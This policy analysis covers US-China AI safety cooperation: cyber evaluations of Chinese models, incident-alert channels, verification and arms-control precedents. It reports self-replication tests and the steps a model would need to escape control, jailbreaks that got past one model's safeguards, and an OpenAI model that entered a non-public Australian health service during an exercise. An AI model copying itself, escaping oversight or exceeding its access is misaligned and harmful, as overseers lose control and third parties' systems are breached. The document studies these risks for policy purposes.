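In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly evaluated Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two tests. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for leading American models, which the institutes did not name (Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, in any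 of 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20 tasks on average.

Zero successes in 41 tasks does not prove that a model lacks the ability. A model that succeeded 7 percent of the time would fail all 41 tasks in about one of every 20 evaluations, because 0.93⁴¹ ≈ 0.05.

The other test, run on a simulated company network, was a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, so a tester who allowed it only one attempt would have had a 90 percent chance of reporting that it could not finish. The network had no defenders, and the two institutes warn that it differs from a real company's systems in other ways.

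### Whether the American tests are fair

CAISI has a political role as well as a technical one. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that when the DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that the results showed the danger of relying on foreign AI. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says its duties include evaluating "adversary" systems for backdoors and foreign influence, and working towards American dominance of international standards. A Chinese official would be very unlikely to accept it as a neutral examiner.

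Some of CAISI's choices also favour American models. Testing for Communist Party narratives is reasonable, but a balanced test would also count how often American models repeat Washington's positions. CAISI's safeguards tests compare American models behind their companies' filters with Chinese models downloaded and run without any. CAISI explains that people who host a model themselves would use it without filters, which is true of a hacker running it on their own server. But most people use Chinese models through an app or a paid service, where the developer can add filters, and CAISI acknowledges that testing those services might give different results.

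There is also good evidence against a simple bias. CAISI found that public hijacking attacks never worked on GLM-5.2, a better result than other open models had. It also gave GLM-5.3 a higher hacking score than Z.ai did. An agency that only wanted to belittle Chinese AI would not have given the higher score, although one that wanted to raise alarm about it might have. Since a high or a low score could serve an American political argument, the best protection is that CAISI publishes its settings and other people can run the same test. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 itself and also placed it close to Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks.

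Private American tests deserve more caution. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but never worked on protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, chose the techniques, and has probably protected its own models against attacks it knows about. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

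### Chinese tests that include American models

In a December 2024 paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI systems could copy themselves. They connected each model to software that let it run commands on a computer and told it to make a working copy of itself. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, succeeded in 5 of 10 trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion, in 9 of 10.

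The paper concluded that both models had crossed a red line, whereas OpenAI and Google had given their own, stronger models the lowest rating for this danger. Much of the disagreement comes from the definition of self-replication. The Fudan models copied files to which they already had access. A model trying to escape from a company would also have to get its weights past the company's security, pay for computers elsewhere and avoid being shut down. UK AISI tested those steps separately in RepliBench, published in April 2025, and found that leading models could do many of them but did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own. The British test is closer to the danger that worries people, though the Fudan test may give an earlier warning.

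The Fudan result cannot show that the Chinese model was better at copying itself, because each model had only 10 trials. The Chinese model succeeded 9 times, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to nearly 100 percent. The other model succeeded 5 times, so its rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 81 percent, and the two ranges overlap.

Shanghai AI Laboratory did a broader study in July 2025, testing models from both countries against the yellow and red lines in its framework. It covered seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed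 it.

Those findings are broadly similar to what Western developers were reporting at the time. Several had begun to add safeguards because they could not rule out biological misuse. But the laboratory wrote the thresholds and judged which models had crossed them, as American companies do with their own frameworks. It also depends on state support and has a stake in the reputation of Chinese AI.

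Chinese testers face a bigger problem with access. American companies give CAISI versions of Claude and GPT with the outer filters switched off. A Chinese institute can at best use the public service, so it tests the model and its filters together. If Claude blocks a request for attack code, the tester records a failure and may underestimate what the model can do. Open American models such as Llama and Ergo are the exception, but they are not America's best.

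### When several countries run the same test

ExploitBench is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University in the US, which makes it the closest thing to a test that both countries have run. Z.ai reported a score for GLM-5.3, and the US and Japanese institutes then tested the model themselves.

| Model | Z.ai | CAISI | UK AISI and CAISI | Japan's institute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | None reported | 21.4% | 24% | 17.5%, then 21.0% with corrected settings |
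| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | About 61% | Not tested | 3.8%, then 52.1% with corrected settings |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None reported | 38.1% | Not tested | 32.6% |

The results agree reasonably well once the Japanese settings are right. CAISI and the Japanese institute rank the three models in the same order. Their scores for GLM-5.3 differ partly because CAISI kept the best of three attempts and the Japanese institute allowed only one. According to *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai also combined results from three rounds and blocked most of the internet to stop the model from looking up answers.

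The Japanese institute's comparison with Claude is less reliable because it retested the two GLM models after changing its settings but reused its earlier score for Claude Opus 4.8. Other settings might have raised Claude's score as well.

Repeating a test this way is cheap, so governments cannot plausibly cite expense as a reason not to check each other's results on an open model. The Japanese institute estimated that running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks cost $679 and took 74 hours of computer time. Three attempts at each task would cost about $2,000.

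Agreement between testers shows that the score is reliable, but not that it measures the danger correctly. They all attacked V8 on its own, without a real browser's other protections. The flaws were already public, so the solutions may have been in a model's training data. If ExploitBench overstates what a model could do to a real target, every tester's results will overstate it by about the same amount.

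eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's figure for Claude Mythos 5, 78.0 percent, which is close to the 76.2 percent that the British and American institutes found for their unnamed leading models. Z.ai may have taken that number from an American publication instead of measuring it, so it is not evidence of a Chinese replication. A Chinese government institute could do one for any open American model, and the results would be more persuasive to Beijing than CAISI's.

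### The network of institutes, and China's place

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, founded a network of government institutes in November 2024. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Its first members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

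The network's members have learned how comparable their tests are by testing the same models. In the first exercise, institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1, and small differences in method changed the results. In a 2025 exercise with prompts in ten languages, including Mandarin, safeguards were slightly weaker outside English. Another exercise tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* then set out the practices for automated tests that members agree on and the questions they have not settled.

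China launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. The association brings together several existing institutions, including Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, and has no single testing team like Britain's. It could join an exercise without joining the network. Chinese researchers can already read the network's published practices and comment on American drafts, such as one on measuring how much a model helps people with a task, which is open for comment until February 2027 (NIST).

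Joining the two countries' tests would be harder when they measure whether a model can help with biological weapons or serious hacking. Good tasks for these tests contain information that no government wants a rival to have, and a developer that sees the tasks can train its model to fail them. Each country will therefore want to keep its own tasks secret.

The two countries could still put their results on one scale by testing the same open models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American institute scores GLM-5.3 at 1,500 and Amazon's Ergo at 1,300 on its secret tasks, while a Chinese institute scores them at 900 and 700 on different secret tasks. The models are 200 points apart on both scales, and the American scores are 600 points higher. If the Chinese institute then scored a closed Chinese model at 1,000, American officials could add 600 and read that as 1,600 on their own scale.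 If the gap had been 200 points in one country and 50 in the other, the two sets of tasks would probably be measuring different abilities, and no simple conversion would work.

Two models are too few to establish this. Officials would want to test perhaps a dozen open models from both countries, with several attempts at each task and published settings. Each institute would reveal only scores, and the other could catch errors in the scores for open models by rerunning the tests. For a closed model, the second institute would still have to trust the government that ran the test.

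## What have Washington and Beijing agreed on AI safety so far?

The US and Chinese governments have made five commitments on AI so far: a declaration they endorsed with other countries, a principle about nuclear weapons, a dialogue, a channel for warning each other of accidents, and an understanding about military decisions. None of these requires either government to let the other inspect a chip, data centre or model, so the separation of their AI stacks has not yet hindered them. A shared scale for test scores would go further than any of these commitments.

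### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

On November 1, 2023, at a summit in Britain, the United States and China joined 26 other countries and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" in the most capable AI models and were particularly worried about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to work together to understand the risks, but accepted no limits, deadlines or duties to report.

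In November 2023, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, and issued no joint statement. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, while Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi reached one specific understanding, in Lima on November 16, 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* called it a first for the two countries, after China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks altogether for months. The promise required little of either government, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision and neither gained any way to check the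 other's command systems.

### The September 2026 summit

AI was only lightly discussed when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). American restrictions had been China's main complaint in Geneva, so leaving them out probably helped.

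Four days later, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trade and finance officials have therefore led much of this work, although most of the governments' technical knowledge of AI risk is elsewhere.

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on Friday, September 25. The White House published its account of the results that night, and the Chinese government published its own on Saturday. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

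| | White House | Chinese government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text keeps the ordinary term for AI. The difference is harmless as long as both governments mean AI in general. It could matter if someone later argued that an incident did not count because the model involved was not superintelligent.

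The two sides had different hopes for the talks. Xi argued that competition in AI gave the countries even more reason to cooperate, according to People's Daily's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who said the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

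### What the incident channel lacks

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff it, what would count as an incident, or what either government should do after a warning. It also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

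Washington and Moscow dealt with a similar problem in 1971. In an agreement on nuclear accidents, each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Neither had to admit inspectors. An AI version would need a trigger that is almost as easy to recognise. "A model has copied itself to computers outside its developer's control" would probably be clear enough, whereas officials would disagree about whether an incident met the standard "a model has behaved dangerously".

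A recent accident shows why the details matter. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to the magazine *Information Age*. If the model had entered a Chinese health ministry's system instead, and Beijing had also learned of it three months later, Chinese security services might have found the intrusion first and blamed American spies.

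A warning can reach the other government only after the developer has noticed the incident and told its own government. A 2025 California law, for example, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A channel that relied on such reports could deliver a warning more than two weeks after the event.

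A call between governments also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States.

The channel works equally well whether a model runs on Nvidia or Ascend chips, because governments send the warnings. Separate AI stacks make it more valuable, since Washington has few other ways to hear quickly about an accident in a Chinese laboratory that uses Chinese chips and clouds. But neither side can tell whether a year without warnings means that the other's laboratories had no accidents or that they kept them secret. An attack on someone else's computers may come to light anyway, but a model's escape attempt that a laboratory stopped internally probably would not.

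### Plans for the November dialogue

Each side described what it wanted from the next round. Bessent's expected agenda included checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions. China's official summary mentioned neither, but Yuyuan Tantian, the state-linked account that had accused the H20 of having a backdoor, published a more detailed list in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* in October. It wanted the two countries to agree on:

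- which situations are a "major risk" and which kinds of model behaviour are a serious loss of control
- which incidents governments must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if they fail to
- a wider framework that includes other countries.

This list covers most of the gaps in the channel. It is also encouraging, because an account that had spread unproven claims about American chips was now arguing for binding rules on reporting accidents. A person on the Chinese side of the talks told the account that September's meeting had been short of time and that the two countries planned to work on specific problems in November.

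The governments had announced no date for the next round by November 17. A November 24 Caixin article by Gilad Abiri still described it as set for that month, and it is unclear whether it took place then. Abiri wanted the dialogue to turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. That is close to Bessent's first item, so it may be the most promising subject for a new commitment. Such a commitment would also be the first to require one side to examine the other's models or trust its test results.

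### The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. US restrictions on remote use of AI chips took effect the same day. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

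The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes two versions. In the first, humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second is much weaker because a general could approve an operation and then leave AI to choose every target.

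Even the stronger version doesn't define "involved", which could describe a person who studies each strike for ten minutes or one who approves a hundred in that time. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side had explained how the understanding would work as of the end of November. Checking it would be very hard, because the same weapon can often run with or without human approval, and a software update could change the setting after an inspector had left.

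### Could the two sides check these commitments?

| Commitment | What each government has to do | Needs inspection to carry out? | What a full check would have to examine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 1, 2023 | Cooperate on understanding AI risks | No | Nothing specific |
| Lima understanding, November 16, 2024 | Keep human control over the use of nuclear weapons | No | Nuclear command systems |
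| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Attend talks | No | Nothing |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Warn the other side of serious incidents | No | Developers' internal records |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 19, 2026 | Involve people in military decisions | No | Software in weapons and command systems |

None of these would require a count of chips or a record of training runs, so they are little evidence of whether the two governments could agree on a training limit. The governments have shown that they can discuss AI while in dispute over chips, but neither has yet accepted an obligation whose violation the other could detect.

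### Wider efforts, and who stayed out

Other governments have tried to bring more countries into AI agreements, but the United States, China or both have usually stayed out. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China endorsed the closing statement, while the United States and Britain refused. On November 9, 2026, France, Canada, four other countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, without the United States or China. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits.

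Three US companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call and so promised to share alerts under it. The US government has not joined and is building a separate channel with Beijing. An accident at one of these companies could therefore require two warnings under two sets of rules, and it would help if both used the same definition of an incident.

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. A week later, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He plans to pursue it through Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so the plan may have to wait until Washington changes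 its position.

China is more willing than the United States to work through large international bodies, and wants to host one. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai, that would coordinate rules and help developing countries use AI. It could give Chinese standards a wider audience, but it would be poorly suited to verification unless Washington joined, and Kratsios has rejected what he calls "a globalist scheme of control".

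### What scientists have recommended

Researchers from both countries have gone further than their governments at meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton from Canada, Stuart Russell from the United States, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from China. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. They also wanted governments to register models and training runs above agreed thresholds of compute or capability. President Biden's reporting rule came close to this, but President Trump revoked it.

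The scientists' most detailed advice on verification came from a meeting in Venice in September 2024. They asked governments, companies and philanthropists to fund methods that would let a state check its own developers' test results and safeguards while protecting secrets. Later, states might use the same methods to check one another's claims, including declarations of large training runs. The scientists suggested independent audits, software records and, eventually, mechanisms on AI chips. They thought experts from several countries should develop and stress-test the methods together, so that no country had to trust a tool that only another understood.

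Audits and software records would suit two separate stacks better than mechanisms on chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting joint work with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust between the governments could hold back even this. A team from each country could, for example, try to defeat the same published design for a network tap, without either country opening a real data centre.

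## Does a world of two blocs make an AI agreement easier?

A limit on AI training would need inspections that none of the existing US-China commitments require. Few writers have asked directly whether two self-sufficient countries could agree on such a limit more easily than two countries that share a chip supply. But many have written about export controls, arms control and the "AI race", and their work includes arguments for both answers.

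### Why two blocs might help

An agreement between two governments has few parties to satisfy. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a US-China pause in AI development mathematically, cites earlier research which found that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake. Scher and colleagues gave their draft treaty a small governing council partly so that it could change the rules quickly. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* puts the number of frontier laboratories in both countries at about two dozen, most of them tied to the state, and warns that rules will be harder to make as commercial networks grow. State ties are more typical of laboratories in China than in the United States, where Anthropic is fighting the Pentagon in court. Even so, a regulator could know two dozen laboratories individually.

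Each government could also police its own suppliers. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, relies on this. In its "Plan A", the American and Chinese governments jointly delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, each would move its chips into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could visit, while other auditors watched the chip factories. The goal is for the US government to account for at least 98.5 percent of China's chips.

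The remaining 1.5 percent would still matter. ChinaTalk estimates that there are 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, and 1.5 percent of that is 27,000, enough to perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 11 days. The American stock is about eight times as large, so 1.5 percent of it would be about 216,000, enough for 10²⁷ FLOP in four and a half months. Equal percentages would therefore give Beijing much more to worry about than Washington, though the difference would shrink if the two countries had similar numbers of chips.

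Self-sufficiency would also remove the fear behind the H20 dispute. In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, Chris McGuire says a possible advantage of letting Chinese laboratories train on American clouds is that Washington could "press a button and shut that all off". McGuire worked on chip controls in the Biden White House, so Chinese officials have reason to take the idea seriously. Washington would have no such control over a laboratory that trains on Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia.

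Parity might also make equal limits easier to accept. *MAD problem* reports the view of Tong Zhao, an arms-control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. Scher and Thiergart describe a very unequal deal, in a scenario where the United States holds about 80 percent of the world's AI chips and China threatens war unless American development slows. The resulting agreement is "mostly one-directional", with most of the monitoring in the United States. The US Senate seems very unlikely to approve such a deal.

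### Why two blocs might not help

Separation deprives the United States of a chokepoint. McGuire explains that five companies, three of them American, make the vast majority of advanced chipmaking equipment, which let Washington claim control over any advanced chip made with American technology. Every Ascend chip that Huawei can make without new foreign equipment weakens that claim.

A common supplier also keeps records that both sides can use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a registry in which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, and later a digital identity for each advanced chip. Such a registry works best when most chips pass through the same few companies. With separate suppliers, each government would have to trust the other country's records.

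Some Americans think talks work best when the United States is far ahead, whereas Zhao's account of Chinese strategists suggests the opposite. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a close race would push companies to release models without proper tests and make governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so a large American lead would also suit its business. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has similarly said that the two countries would not be having the same discussions if China were ahead (quoted in Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*).

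If Washington prefers to negotiate from a lead and Beijing prefers to negotiate as an equal, no size of gap suits both. A pause would make this worse, because a country six months behind would be agreeing to stay six months behind. Friedman objects to Plan A on these grounds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Friedman argues that monitoring can show whether a country has broken a rule, but doesn't give the country a reason to keep accepting it as technology, leaders and relative power change.

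Each side may also suspect the other of racing. Asked whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) expects leaders with no information about the other side's safeguards to assume the worst. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says China may not be racing towards superintelligence now but could feel compelled to start if enough people describe the situation as a race. Separate stacks make suspicion more likely, because American companies learn less about Chinese laboratories that buy nothing from them.

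A third country could buy chips from both blocs and sign no agreement. Chatham House already advises middle powers to avoid depending on an AI stack they do not control. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up within a couple of years. They expect the two powers to bring in nearly everyone else through incentives and sanctions. That would be easier if neither bloc let countries escape the other's sanctions.

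National Institute for Public Policy (2026) objects more generally that China takes the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to prevent their enforcement, so shared rules would mostly restrict the United States. If that is true, it was also true when China bought nearly all its AI chips from Nvidia, but at that time Washington could have punished a breach by stopping the sales.

### When cheating pays

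A simple model shows how these arguments interact. A government keeps to an agreement when

G < p × L,

where G is its gain from cheating, p is the chance that the other side detects it, and L is its loss if that happens. With G = 10 and L = 40, p must exceed 10 ÷ 40 = 25 percent.

Gan's model follows the same rule, using illustrative payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 from a joint pause, 3.2 from a secret advance that the other side misses, and 1.0 from the open race that follows if the other side notices and restarts its own programme. The gain from cheating is 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7 and the loss from detection is 3.2 − 1.0 = 2.2, so deterring cheating requires a detection probability p of at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 32 percent. Deterrence at that minimum has limits, because a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

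Separate stacks change G and L, and not always in the same direction. The table gives invented numbers for China's decision.

| Situation | G | L | Detection chance needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 10 | 40 | 25% |
| Washington can no longer punish a breach by cutting off chips | 10 | 25 | 40% |
| Beijing no longer wants hidden chips as insurance against an American off switch | 7 | 40 | 17.5% |
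| A small secret lead is worth more against a near-equal rival | 14 | 40 | 35% |
| All three changes | 11 | 25 | 44% |

Separation also lowers p. Suppose that a common supplier's records would expose a breach 20 percent of the time, and that inspectors, satellites and informants would independently expose it 25 percent of the time. Together they would detect

1 − (0.8 × 0.75) = 40 percent of breaches,

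which is comfortably above the 25 percent that the starting case requires. Without the records the chance falls to 25 percent, well short of the 44 percent in the last row. Better inspections could make up the difference, but they would have to detect nearly twice as many breaches.

The answer depends on the invented numbers. If insurance against an off switch accounted for 8 of the original 10 points of gain, instead of 3, G would end up at 6 and the required chance would be 24 percent, just below the chance the remaining methods provide. It would therefore help to know how much Beijing fears American control of its chips, but the evidence from the H20 affair is mixed.

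Two blocs could make China a less reliable partner but the United States a more reliable one. If the United States cheated, a China with plenty of chips could restart its programme and soon threaten the American lead, whereas a weak rival could do little. If that threat raised Washington's loss from being caught (L) from 25 to 40, the chance of detection needed to deter it from cheating would fall from 40 to 25 percent.

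In Gan's model, parity also leaves less time to detect cheating. The chance of detection is

p = 1 − e^(−mw),

where m is the expected number of findings per month and w is the number of months before a secret advance becomes decisive. In the main example, the weaker country starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. That source dries up as it catches up, so it needs 12 months to draw level with a leader that has stopped. Monitoring with m = 0.032 then gives p ≈ 32 percent. If the weaker country has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and the same monitoring gives

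1 − e^(−0.032 × 4.4) ≈ 13 percent.

Restoring the original chance takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

The time available also shrinks during a pause, because both countries keep adding chips that a secret project could use. In the main example, the agreement can hold for almost 19 months, after which deterrence costs more than either country gains from cooperating. With equal compute, it cannot start unless the cost of monitoring falls by about half. Parity could therefore make an agreement easier to sign but shorten its life. Gan finds that the example agreement lasts until month 25.5 if both countries also commit to the same safety research and let each other verify it, because cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable.

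L also depends on whether the other side would retaliate. Gan considers a case in which an open race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. A leader who believed that would rather tolerate cheating than join the race, so no amount of monitoring would deter the cheating. In this case, the threat to race becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

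### The precedent of separate missile industries

The United States and the Soviet Union built their missiles in separate industries with no common supplier, yet in 1972 they signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Each side checked the other's compliance mainly with its own satellites. Satellite images showed missile silos but not missiles in storage, so the negotiators limited launchers rather than missiles. Both governments promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them.

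The SALT limits allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054. American negotiators accepted this because the United States led in bombers and in missiles with several warheads. Senator Henry Jackson then persuaded Congress to ask that no later treaty set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. This suggests that a trailing country might reject a freeze even if it is ahead in something else.

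The United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into their sites only after the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They exchanged lists of missiles and sites and sent inspectors to check them. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet.

The treaty also put inspectors at factory gates. Until 2001, American inspectors monitored a plant in Votkinsk that had assembled the banned SS-20, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors monitored one in Utah. The Votkinsk plant still made a permitted missile with a similar first stage, so the Americans could X-ray shipments large enough to hide an SS-20. Inspectors outside a Chinese chip-packaging plant would have much the same job, which they could do even if Huawei bought nothing from American companies.

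Chips are harder to monitor than missiles. A Soviet SS-20 missile was about 16 metres long, while an AI chip fits in a suitcase. Huawei shipped about 3,200 AI chips a day in the first half of 2026, more than all the missiles the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed under the INF Treaty. The treaty also banned a class of missile entirely, so finding even one would have proved a violation. An AI agreement would leave millions of chips in legal use, and inspectors would have to find out what they were being used for.

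Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, compare chips with uranium. An inspector can measure how enriched a country's uranium is, but a computation leaves no physical trace in the chip. Nuclear inspectors can also estimate how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb and schedule their visits accordingly, but nobody can predict AI progress that well. They propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, with a published design that every country could examine.

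Gan cites Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can also threaten a country's security. Gan's monitoring cost does not include this danger, so the agreements in the model may be easier to reach than real ones. The problem is probably worse for AI than for missiles, because inspectors in a data centre would be close to a company's most valuable trade secrets.

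The precedent may also carry little weight in Beijing. McGuire, who once worked on nuclear arms control with Russia, says Chinese officials see arms control as something the United States did to the Soviet Union to win the Cold War. The podcast's host, Sebastian Mallaby, found people in China more open to AI governance than that suggests, though he spoke with academics and company leaders. McGuire also recalls a smaller success that may be easier to repeat. The Americans and Russians quietly cooperated on locks that stop a stolen nuclear weapon from working, because each wanted the other's weapons to be secure.

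The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. Russia denied the accusation, and the treaty's inspections, which might have settled the dispute, had ended in 2001.

### Whether there are only two blocs

The phrase "two blocs" fits China better than the United States, whose stack also depends on companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. An agreement that bound the American side would also need cooperation from those four governments. Chatham House notes that Washington's policy changes have already made planning difficult for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan.

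Taiwan would be the hardest case. If American auditors worked in Chinese chip factories, Beijing would expect to send its own auditors to the factories that make Nvidia's chips, and most of those factories are in Taiwan. Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory, and Taiwan's government would be very reluctant to admit Chinese officials. Both might accept auditors from a neutral country, but the agreement would then involve more than two governments.

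China's stack is not fully separate either. Anthropic wants Washington to restrict the servicing of older lithography machines in Chinese factories. That would not matter if the factories could maintain the machines without foreign help. China's stack will probably become more separate as Huawei uses up its stock of foreign memory chips.

Other countries belong partly to both blocs or to neither. The Gulf states have accepted American security conditions to get American chips, yet they also host Chinese cloud companies. Europe buys American chips, writes its own AI law and has its own model developers. A deal between the United States and China might still be the best way to start, since they have the most capable laboratories. But it would need the cooperation of other chip-making countries from the first day and of chip-buying countries soon afterwards.

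The claim that each government can police its own companies also needs caution. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither country has an institution with clear authority to evaluate frontier models. A government that cannot say which office would decide will struggle to make a credible promise to the other side.

### Chip sales as a bargaining tool

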